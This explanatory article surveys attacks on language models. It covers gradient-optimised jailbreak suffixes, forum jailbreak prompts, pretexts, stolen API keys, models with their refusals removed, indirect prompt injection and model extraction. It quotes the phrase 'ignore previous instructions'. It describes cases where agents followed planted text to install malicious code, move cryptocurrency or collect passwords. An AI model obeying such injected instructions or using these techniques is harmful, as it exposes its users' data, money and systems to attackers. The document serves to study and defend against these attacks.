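A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built on something that jailbreakers had already exploited. A model that begins its answer by agreeing to a harmful request usually goes on to fulfil it. The team therefore looked for a suffix, a string of tokens added after the request, that makes an agreeing opening more likely. The suffix should minimise

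loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

where p is the probability the model gives to that opening. Raising p from 0.01% to 50% lowers the loss from 9.2 to 0.7.

As with the bytes of a file, an attacker can't change a token by a small fraction, so the method replaces whole tokens:

1. The attacker adds an arbitrary suffix to the request and runs both through an open-weight model, which anyone can download.
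2. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss.
3. The attacker tests a sample of the most promising replacements on the model and keeps the best.
4. The attacker repeats the process from the new suffix.

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 single-token replacements. Zou's team used the gradient to narrow the choice, so they tested only 512 replacements at each step, or 256,000 over 500 steps. To find one suffix that worked on many requests, they added up the losses for 25 requests. They also optimized the suffix on several open models together to make it more likely to work on others.

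When the team computed a suffix on a model and tried it on the same model with 100 new requests, it worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. They then sent suffixes computed on Vicuna and similar models to commercial chatbots, with 388 harmful requests:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asking the model to open by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
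| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People usually cite the last row, but its figures are for an attacker who keeps trying suffixes until one works. For PaLM 2, an attack counted as successful if at least one of eight answers complied. OpenAI's models may also have been unusually easy targets, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a good substitute for those models.

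One member of Zou's team also took the requests that GPT-3.5 still refused and spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each by hand. Nearly all of these requests then worked.

### Later models and filters

Claude 2 already resisted almost every suffix in 2023. Zou's team had shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing them. Such suffixes usually look like gibberish, which a filter can look for. Companies also began to check requests and answers with separate models. If a filter reads the answer, an attacker must get the chatbot to agree and also get the harmful text past a second model whose weights are private. In a risk report, Anthropic lists such real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, along with later monitoring, access controls, a bounty programme for reported flaws and rapid response.

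This doesn't rule out computed jailbreaks, but two years after Zou's paper, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still judged gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They explain that a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They describe the existing automated attacks as slow and expensive, and write that expert humans routinely do better. Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the 2023 paper, so they had no obvious reason to play down its method.

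### Prompts from forums and pretexts from offenders

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources on four platforms and traced them to 803 user accounts and 131 communities. Most accounts were active only briefly, but 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones, and typically combined several tricks, such as deceiving the model or inventing a setting in which its rules didn't apply. The most effective prompts worked almost every time on the models of 2023, including models that refused the same questions when asked directly.

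The collection is now mainly of historical interest because companies have acted against such prompts. It also doesn't show how many contributors wanted the forbidden answers and how many enjoyed the puzzle. AI companies' threat reports are better evidence of real attacks because they describe people who used the answers.

Many attackers lied to chatbots about who they were. Google reported in November 2025 that an attacker had asked its chatbot Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini refused, but it gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which people break into practice systems. The attacker used the same story for several weeks. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published in May, describes a group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while looking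 for flaws in router software. Such stories are hard to filter out because real auditors and students ask the same questions.

Other offenders reworded their requests but kept the substance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who ran a propaganda operation through a local radio station. The operator used Claude to score the staff's articles, partly on political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and continued. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

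Splitting up a job can also hide its purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write prompts for videos, apparently for use in other companies' models. Each company then sees only part of the work. Anthropic found Chinese-speaking hackers who had a lead AI agent divide an intrusion into tasks for many other agents. The main benefit there was probably speed, since the agents could work in parallel.

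### Stolen keys and pooled accounts

A good pretext is of little use once the company has banned the account, so offenders get more accounts, much as spammers do. Google's May report describes a China-linked group that tried to use a script to register premium chatbot accounts automatically, including completing the CAPTCHA and the text-message check. Another pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

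Stealing someone else's access to a model is even better for an attacker. Companies that build products on a model are billed through an API key, a password that their software sends with each request. Anthropic points out that a thief can resell a stolen key, run the model at the victim's expense, and make their own activity look like the victim's. One French-speaking activist wrote a tool that searched public software containers for exposed keys and rotated among the ones that worked. The activist used stolen keys for a month in a campaign against European political organisations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

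Demand for such access is growing. The average black-market price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Some sellers cheat their customers. One group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' Anthropic logins.

None of these cases involved a computed suffix. This absence is stronger evidence than the phishing pages provide, because a chatbot company can read the whole attack in its logs, and a string of gibberish is easier to notice than a faint pattern in a logo. But Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and companies cannot report attacks they missed. Offenders may also have had little need for jailbreaks, since much of the help they wanted, such as translation or ordinary programming, is harmless in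 itself.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known jailbreaks or planted instructions. Nasr's team, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wanted to know how such defences hold up against attackers who adapt. They chose 12, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two were meant to stop jailbreaks and ten to stop indirect prompt injection. They fall into four groups:

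- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text or markings to the prompt to keep the model to its task or its rules.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The team used four kinds of attack. The first was Zou's gradient method. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the team trained a language model to propose attacks that scored better. This also uses gradients, but from the attacker's own model rather than the target. The third was a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth kind came from more than 500 people, who competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

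The gradient method was tested only against RPO, where it had a success rate of 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. One shared defence is too few to rank the two methods, but the team used the other attacks everywhere else, which shows that they expected those attacks to work.

For most of the injection defences, Nasr's team compared the search with a fixed attack text that comes with a standard test for AI agents. These are the success rates against two models from 2025:

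| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
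| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who tested a defence with it could report a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. PIGuard held up best against the search on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Testing with a fixed list of prompts measures protection against people who copy prompts from a forum, but not against someone like Google's capture-the-flag player, who changed the story after one refusal. Changing the story took no special skill, so adaptive testing is relevant to ordinary offenders as well as experts. Nasr's team accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

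Humans did best overall. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

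Nasr and colleagues count a defence as broken if any adaptive attack gets through reliably, and they deliberately ignore the resources the attack needs. But the number of attempts matters to a company that bans accounts. In one contest scenario, 11.1% of submissions fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defence, and 0.4% did with the MELON defence, or about one in 9 against one in 250. That would make a difference to an attacker who loses an account after a few suspicious messages, even though MELON counts as broken. MELON didn't help consistently, however. With it, the rate on GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, though such small differences may reflect who happened to take part.

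*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws eight lessons from Microsoft's attacks on more than 100 of its own products. One is that attackers don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. Microsoft's testers try to imitate real attacks on the whole product, but their attacks were still demonstrations.

### Models with their refusals removed

All of this concerns chatbots that a company runs on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and alter the model itself. They can then use it without an account, and nobody monitors the conversations.

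There are two main ways to remove a model's refusals. One is to retrain the model on examples of compliance, using the gradient with respect to its weights, until it is likely to comply. The other, abliteration, looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses that pattern. Basic abliteration requires full access to the model but no gradients.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted such models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, at least 1,055 accounts published 3,471 models with their safety training deliberately weakened or removed. Others repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 per original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Deleting an original achieves little because the copies remain under other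 names and on other sites.

People published about 89 altered models a month before November 2025, when a new tool reduced abliteration to a single command, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool was used to make 54% of new originals in early 2026, so retraining is no longer the most common way to alter a model.

Other counts are higher. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that found 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000 for *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the models' use in cybercrime. The totals aren't directly comparable, since the researchers used different search methods and 10a Labs separated originals from copies. 10a Labs also sorted its finds with a language model, whose accuracy it didn't check by hand. But the models are easy to get. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined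 ten open models and found that versions without refusals were already public for nine of them.

It is harder to establish how people use altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that included or recommended one. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The largest group, at 37%, was general chatbots. Published code doesn't show whether anyone committed a crime with it, and neither count includes people who run a model privately. According to SiliconANGLE, Google has seen one suspected case in which a group with alleged links to China installed open models in cloud systems it had broken into. This would have kept the group's prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial chatbots.

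### Whether the slogan survives

A fraudster who retrains a model to write scams has complete white-box access and computes gradients for hours, so the claim that "real attackers don't compute gradients" is literally false here. The tools are free, and one altered model serves any number of later requests. The attack-cost rule favours computation in this case because the attacker retrains the model only once and the defender can't change the copy afterwards.

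But the slogan came from people who defend working products, and retraining a downloaded model doesn't bypass such a product's defenses. Retraining is more like the developers' own training than like Zou's attack, which becomes pointless on the retrained model because there are no refusals left to overcome. Most users of altered models don't compute anything either. They download a model from one of about a thousand producers, who may be a hobbyist with no criminal purpose.

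The slogan therefore still fits the known misuse of hosted chatbots, but it doesn't describe open models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. The report called the methods for protecting open models immature, though it cited evidence that removing harmful material from the training data makes misuse harder. A model that never learned something dangerous can't reveal it when someone removes its refusals, although a determined user could still try to teach it to the model.

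## Hidden instructions aimed at AI agents

Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user is the victim, not the attacker. The possible damage depends on what the AI system reading the planted instructions can do. A chatbot that only summarises pages can at worst give a false summary. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools, may be able to run commands, send emails or make payments, often with its user's permissions.

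### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

When a user asks an agent to summarise a page, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page. The model receives this as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", as Rijo (2026) puts it in *Explaining prompt injection*. It then calculates the probability of each possible next token from the whole sequence, so a sentence on the page affects the result in the same way as a sentence from the user.

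Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and carelessly written programs pasted that text into their own database commands. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Developers can put markers around the page and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but this only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. Spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr's team broke, uses such markers.

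Even a model that could always identify the source of a sentence would still need a way to determine whether to follow it. Users often want an agent to follow written instructions, such as an installation guide. Developers also write rules for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agents are supposed to follow. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding such a file in a customer's Downloads folder, with an instruction to install a package already known to be malicious. The company said it had stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't determine how the file got there (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*).

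Google's security team doesn't expect a complete fix for indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Strengthening injected text by computation

Researchers can optimise an injection in much the same way as Zou's team optimised jailbreak suffixes. The attacker looks for text that minimises

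loss = −log p(attacker's action | user's request + page + injected text)

where the attacker's action might be a command that sends a file to a certain address. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so they average the loss over many plausible requests, just as the designer of a road-sign sticker averages over camera angles. Suppose one text gives the action a probability of 60% when the user wants a summary but 1% when the user asks a specific question. Its average loss is about 2.6. A text that reaches 40% in both cases has an average loss of 0.9, so the attacker prefers it.

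Computing the gradient of this loss requires the model's weights, or those of a similar model for a transfer attack. Google also tests Gemini with methods that need only a score for how close an injection comes to working. The programmer Simon Willison explained in early 2025 that one of these methods adds random tokens to the end of the injection and checks whether the score rises or falls. Another tries different versions of the injection and drops the weak ones. Google can read such scores from its own model, but outsiders usually can't.

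Attackers often don't need a score, because many agents are products that anyone can buy. An attacker can set up the same agent, test a draft of the injection on it and reword the draft, all without alerting the victim. A spammer who tests pictures on Facebook loses accounts, whereas an attacker who tests a coding agent at home mainly pays for its use. This makes guessing cheaper, which reduces the advantage of computation over guessing.

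Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on agents, some of which don't involve injected text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstration attacks that four research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that any installed browser extension could fake a user's click with six lines of code and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail. The flaw was in ordinary code that didn't check whether the click was real.

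### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often web pages contain instructions aimed at AI agents. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly equivalent to websites). They gathered typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", from earlier research and reports, and varied the wording until they had 3,963 phrases. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index servers connected to the internet.

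The software found 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, some individually and others in groups with the same structure. They confirmed 15,387 injections.

Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of the injections, on 9,676 pages, or about 8 affected pages per million addresses. The pages belonged to 285 hosts, an average of about 34 per host. The remaining 3,312 injections came from targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, which can't show how common injections are.

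Site operators had put in 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% were in material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job adverts, and only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other posts by visitors. Among the pages for which the Internet Archive had a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Some were in white text on a white background or in tiny lettering. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. Agents whose software passes on only the page's text would never receive these.

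The team sorted the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, was an order for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. About 99% of all injections were plain orders for the model to drop its task. That figure is partly due to how the team searched, because many of the search phrases were orders of this kind.

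### Attack or self-defence

Khodayari's team also judged what each injection was for:

| Aim | Classification | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly through garbage output | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Improving a reputation, for example through forced praise | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtaining data | Offensive | 13 | 10 |
| Protecting content or personal information | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 |
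| Detecting AI bots | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Neither | 2,632 | 121 |

The counts add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several aims. Offensive injections outnumber defensive ones, but the "offensive" label is doubtful for the largest category, disruptive injections. These were mostly aimed at crawlers and scrapers, which collect a site's content automatically. Disruptive injections appeared on 1,864 of the collection's 2,042 hosts and protective ones on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts had both. Many of those hosts' owners probably wanted to spoil the scraper's results to protect their content.

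Of the 13 injections designed to extract data, nine targeted the system's own hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets. Security researchers worry most about this kind of attack, but it accounted for fewer than one in 1,000 injections.

In December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool had returned instructions to his AI agent instead of ordinary answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to provide his login name, email address and public IP address, the location of his project's code, and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were meant to counter suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them. The developer did not supply any of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

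### How often models complied

To test whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four versions: plain text, the page's code, the server's full response, and a structured outline of the page as a browser displays it. The team checked the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

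| Models | Trials | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) | 195 (16.2%) |
| Medium | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) | 284 (14.2%) |
| Large | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) | 144 (12.0%) |
| Closed-source | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) | 31 (3.9%) |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received plain text. Plain text doesn't show whether a sentence was invisible or in a comment on the original page, so the injection looks like ordinary content. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when models received the full server response, but about a quarter of those trials failed, mainly because the input was too long for the model. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by switching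 to German.

These rates don't predict how well a determined attacker would do. They are averages over 100 wordings, and many of their writers may never have tested them on a model. An attacker could test all 100 and use only the ones that work. The trials also measured only the text of a summary, not whether an agent would send a file or spend money. An agent's safeguards could make those actions less likely, but a long task with many pages could give the attacker more chances.

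### Google's scan and the rise in malicious cases

In April 2026, Google published findings from a scan of Common Crawl for hidden instructions. It searched for familiar phrases, used Gemini to classify each match by purpose, and had people review the results. It found many pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, as well as requests to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site had instructions meant to send agents to a page that never finished loading.

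Google counted some injections as malicious because they tried to steal data or delete files on the user's computer. This category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could represent a few pages or many. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Its example of data theft was a site owner's experiment. Google expects the number and quality of attacks to increase as agents become more capable.

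The two studies broadly agree, but they aren't independent. Both used Common Crawl, and both started from known phrases.

### Scam pages and tools for sale

Security companies have found more purposeful injections, although all the companies in this part sell protection against them. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve the page. The attackers shrank some of the text to zero size, moved some off the screen and encoded some so that a script would assemble it only after the page had loaded. They also put invisible characters between letters and replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

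The attackers delivered much the same instruction in many ways, presumably hoping that one would reach the AI advertisement reviewer. They had labelled the methods in the code, which might mean that they were still testing them. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a reviewer in actual use.

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda found hidden instructions in a phishing email (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and invisible text for an AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as urgent in an inbox summary. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Three months earlier, its competitor Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments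 (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

Criminals can also rent tools for this. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described adverts on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. A calendar may add an invitation automatically, and an assistant may then read it before the user has accepted it.

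Proofpoint calls the methods experimental, and an advert doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone buys it. One sample PDF contained an instruction for the agent to send all spreadsheets to an email address, but in a part of the file that an agent might never read. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change methods because tricking people still works so well. That fits the attack-cost rule, since even with a cheap subscription, switching makes sense only if injections earn more than ordinary phishing.

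### What a phrase search can't find

Neither web scan can show whether attackers use optimised text. A gradient-based attack may produce a string of nonsense that nobody could list in advance as a search phrase. If the attacker adds the nonsense to a plain order, as in the Google test that Willison described, a search may still find the order, but it will miss text that the attacker optimised as a whole. It can also miss readable injections that a language model wrote and improved, because these don't have to use stock phrases.

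Khodayari's team considered a method that could detect nonsense. It measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−[log p(t₁) + … + log p(t_n)] / n)

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. The perplexity is 20 if every token in a text has a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The team rejected the method because of the computing it would need. Their pages came to about 200 tebibytes, or roughly 55 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. Product codes and program code can also look like nonsense, so the reviewers would have had to sort out many false alarms.

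The searches have other gaps. Khodayari and colleagues may have missed injections in other languages, and they didn't look for text inside images. A site can show an injection to AI agents but hide it from Common Crawl. Common Crawl also lacks most social media and everything behind a login, including people's inboxes. Alibaba Cloud's instructions arrived in responses to a program's requests, where no web crawler would have seen them. Khodayari's team therefore describe their count as a lower bound, and Google acknowledges it might have missed uncommon phrases.

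### The bug report that reached Cline's users

The best-documented case of harm began with the title of a bug report. In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read and sort each new bug report (an "issue") in their public GitHub repository. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and that the agent could run commands on the machine GitHub provided for the job.

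In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the flaw and demonstrating it on a copy of the project, where Claude ran his harmless code in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, received no answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

Someone else had already used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January that copied Khan's test. From the traces, the attack appears to have gone as follows:

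1. The attacker opened an issue whose title told the agent to install a supposed helper program before running its usual commands, and then to carry on sorting the issue.
2. The agent installed the program, which ran the attacker's code.
3. The code filled the project's cache, a store of files shared between automated jobs, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deleted the genuine files, and the code put altered ones in their place.
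4. The job that published Cline's nightly test version loaded the altered files, which gave the attacker the keys for publishing Cline.

The agent had no access to those keys and couldn't change Cline's source code, but it could write to a cache that a more privileged job trusted.

Cline tried to cancel all the keys in February but deleted the wrong one for npm. On 17 February, someone used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. The altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Automated systems also download packages, so fewer developers may have been affected than that title suggests. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

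Bargury believes that the intruder was probably a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. The day before the attack on Cline, the same account had targeted a test project that the software company New Relic set up for bug hunters. On 10 February, Khan also received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working keys for Cline. A thief would have had little reason to send such a warning. But publishing an altered program to thousands of unsuspecting users goes well beyond a normal test, so the case is hard to classify as either a demonstration or a field attack.

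The title presented the installation as a normal step in the agent's work and contained no order to ignore earlier instructions. It was online for only about five minutes before the attacker changed it to "user error". A phrase search of a monthly web archive would almost certainly have missed it.

### A payment order in Morse code

In May 2026, an attacker used one AI system to send a command to another. Bankrbot is an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions when it receives a command on X. It had automatically created a wallet for Grok, the chatbot that answers questions there. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), the attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the result, an instruction for Bankrbot to send tokens. Bankrbot treated this as a command from the wallet's owner and transferred 3 billion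 units of a cryptocurrency called DRB.

CryptoSlate valued the stolen cryptocurrency at between $155,000 and $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives similar figures. A Bankr developer said that 80% had been returned, which would leave a loss of about $31,000 to $40,000 unless the attacker later returned the rest. The original post has been deleted, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions of it.

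The attacker asked Grok directly, as any user can, to decode a message in Morse code. That is a harmless request, so a Grok that was harder to jailbreak might still have decoded it. The injection was indirect only for Bankrbot, which read the order in Grok's reply. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's posts to prevent this, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software. The attacker had also prepared the wallet, reportedly by using a membership token that gave it wider permission to transfer money.

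### Malware that gives orders to coding agents

The largest losses came from an attack in August 2025 on Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* reports that the attackers first exploited an ordinary flaw in the project's automated jobs and stole a key for publishing its packages. They then published versions with a malicious script that ran on installation. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes how the script checked whether the victim had a command-line agent based on Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started the agent with settings that let it act without asking the user for permission, and prompted it to search the computer for sensitive files.

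The script collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet files and posted them in public projects under the victims' own GitHub accounts. The security company Hive Pro reports that the attack leaked data from more than 1,700 users and exposed over 6,700 private code projects. Socket, Okta and Hive Pro all sell security products, but outsiders could check the leak in the public GitHub projects.

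The malware was already running on the victim's computer and sent instructions directly to the agent, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection in the strict sense. The malware could also have searched for files without AI. Using agents meant the attackers didn't have to list every place a developer might keep a password, but it's unclear how much of the loss was due to the agents.

A worm called SANDWORM_MODE, which spread through npm packages in February 2026, came closer to a true injection. It added a false tool server to the settings of coding assistants such as Claude Desktop and Cursor. An assistant reads a short description of each tool to learn when to use it. According to CyberInsider, the worm's tools had harmless names such as "scan_dependencies", but their descriptions contained instructions to collect passwords and access keys without informing the user. The worm also searched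 for API keys for nine AI providers. SC Media reports that Socket, which analysed the worm, couldn't tell whether it came from the people who wrote Shai-Hulud, the earlier npm worm, or from an imitator.

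## Copying a model through its public interface

Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers and use them to build a copy. Researchers who study model extraction usually try to do this with as few well-chosen queries as possible. Chinese companies have allegedly copied skills from the leading American chatbots by sending well over 100 million requests, most of them ordinary, through thousands of accounts.

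### Solving for the weights

An attacker can copy the simplest models exactly. Suppose a service scores inputs that have two features with the formula

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and keeps w₁, w₂ and b secret. Three queries reveal them:

1. The attacker submits x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 and gets a score of 0.5. Both products are zero, so b is 0.5.
2. The attacker submits x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and gets 2.5, so w₁ is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.
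3. The attacker submits x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and gets −0.5, so w₂ is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

The copy now gives the same score as the original for every input. The attacker needs one more query than there are features, as with the 1,000-feature classifier.

Many services return a probability p instead of a score. If the model uses the logistic formula, the attacker can recover the score as log(p / (1 − p)). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) used this kind of algebra to copy models hosted by Amazon. If the service returns only a verdict, the attacker can find only the ratios between the three numbers, because doubling all of them doesn't change any verdict.

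In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used linear algebra to recover the last layer of commercial language models. This layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because this step is linear, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h basic lists. An attacker can therefore find h by counting how many lists of scores it takes before every new one is a weighted sum of those already collected. The attacker can then work out the layer itself, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

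"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) showed that the last layer of a language model could be copied through its public interface. The interfaces didn't show the scores for every possible next token, but the researchers reconstructed them using a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5's would cost less than $2,000. The attack also revealed the size of a hidden layer, which the companies had kept secret, but one layer isn't enough to run a copy of the model. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

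### Training a substitute

Researchers usually copy a whole network by training a substitute on the target's outputs. An attacker can use fewer queries by training a rough substitute first, then querying the target with inputs that the substitute classifies with low confidence. A picture that the substitute scores as 51% cat and 49% dog is more useful for further training than one it already scores as 99% cat.

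Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and examined the 47 that dealt with image classifiers. Only a small minority of the 47 defined a threat model, and some of those never tested it. The reviewers mostly had to infer from the experiments what the attacker was assumed to know. In some papers the attacker has pictures from the same source as the target's training data, and in others only unrelated pictures or none at all. Some attackers see the model's output probabilities, while others see only its labels. As a result, only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with each other.

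Papers also differ in whether they measure success by accuracy, the share of inputs that the copy gets right, or by fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. Suppose the target and the copy each misjudge ten pictures out of 100, with no overlap. The copy has 90% accuracy, the same as the target, but only 80% fidelity. Fidelity matters most for a transfer attack, whereas a commercial rival would care more about accuracy because it would rather not copy the target's mistakes.

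Oliynyk's team add that earlier work overlooked the advantage of starting from a model that has already learned something similar. The companies in the current dispute have this advantage because they all develop their own large models.

### What the American companies reported

Developers call it distillation when they train one model on the answers of a stronger one, and they often do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. For each question, the developer adjusts the weaker model's weights to reduce

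loss = −log p(stronger model's answer | question)

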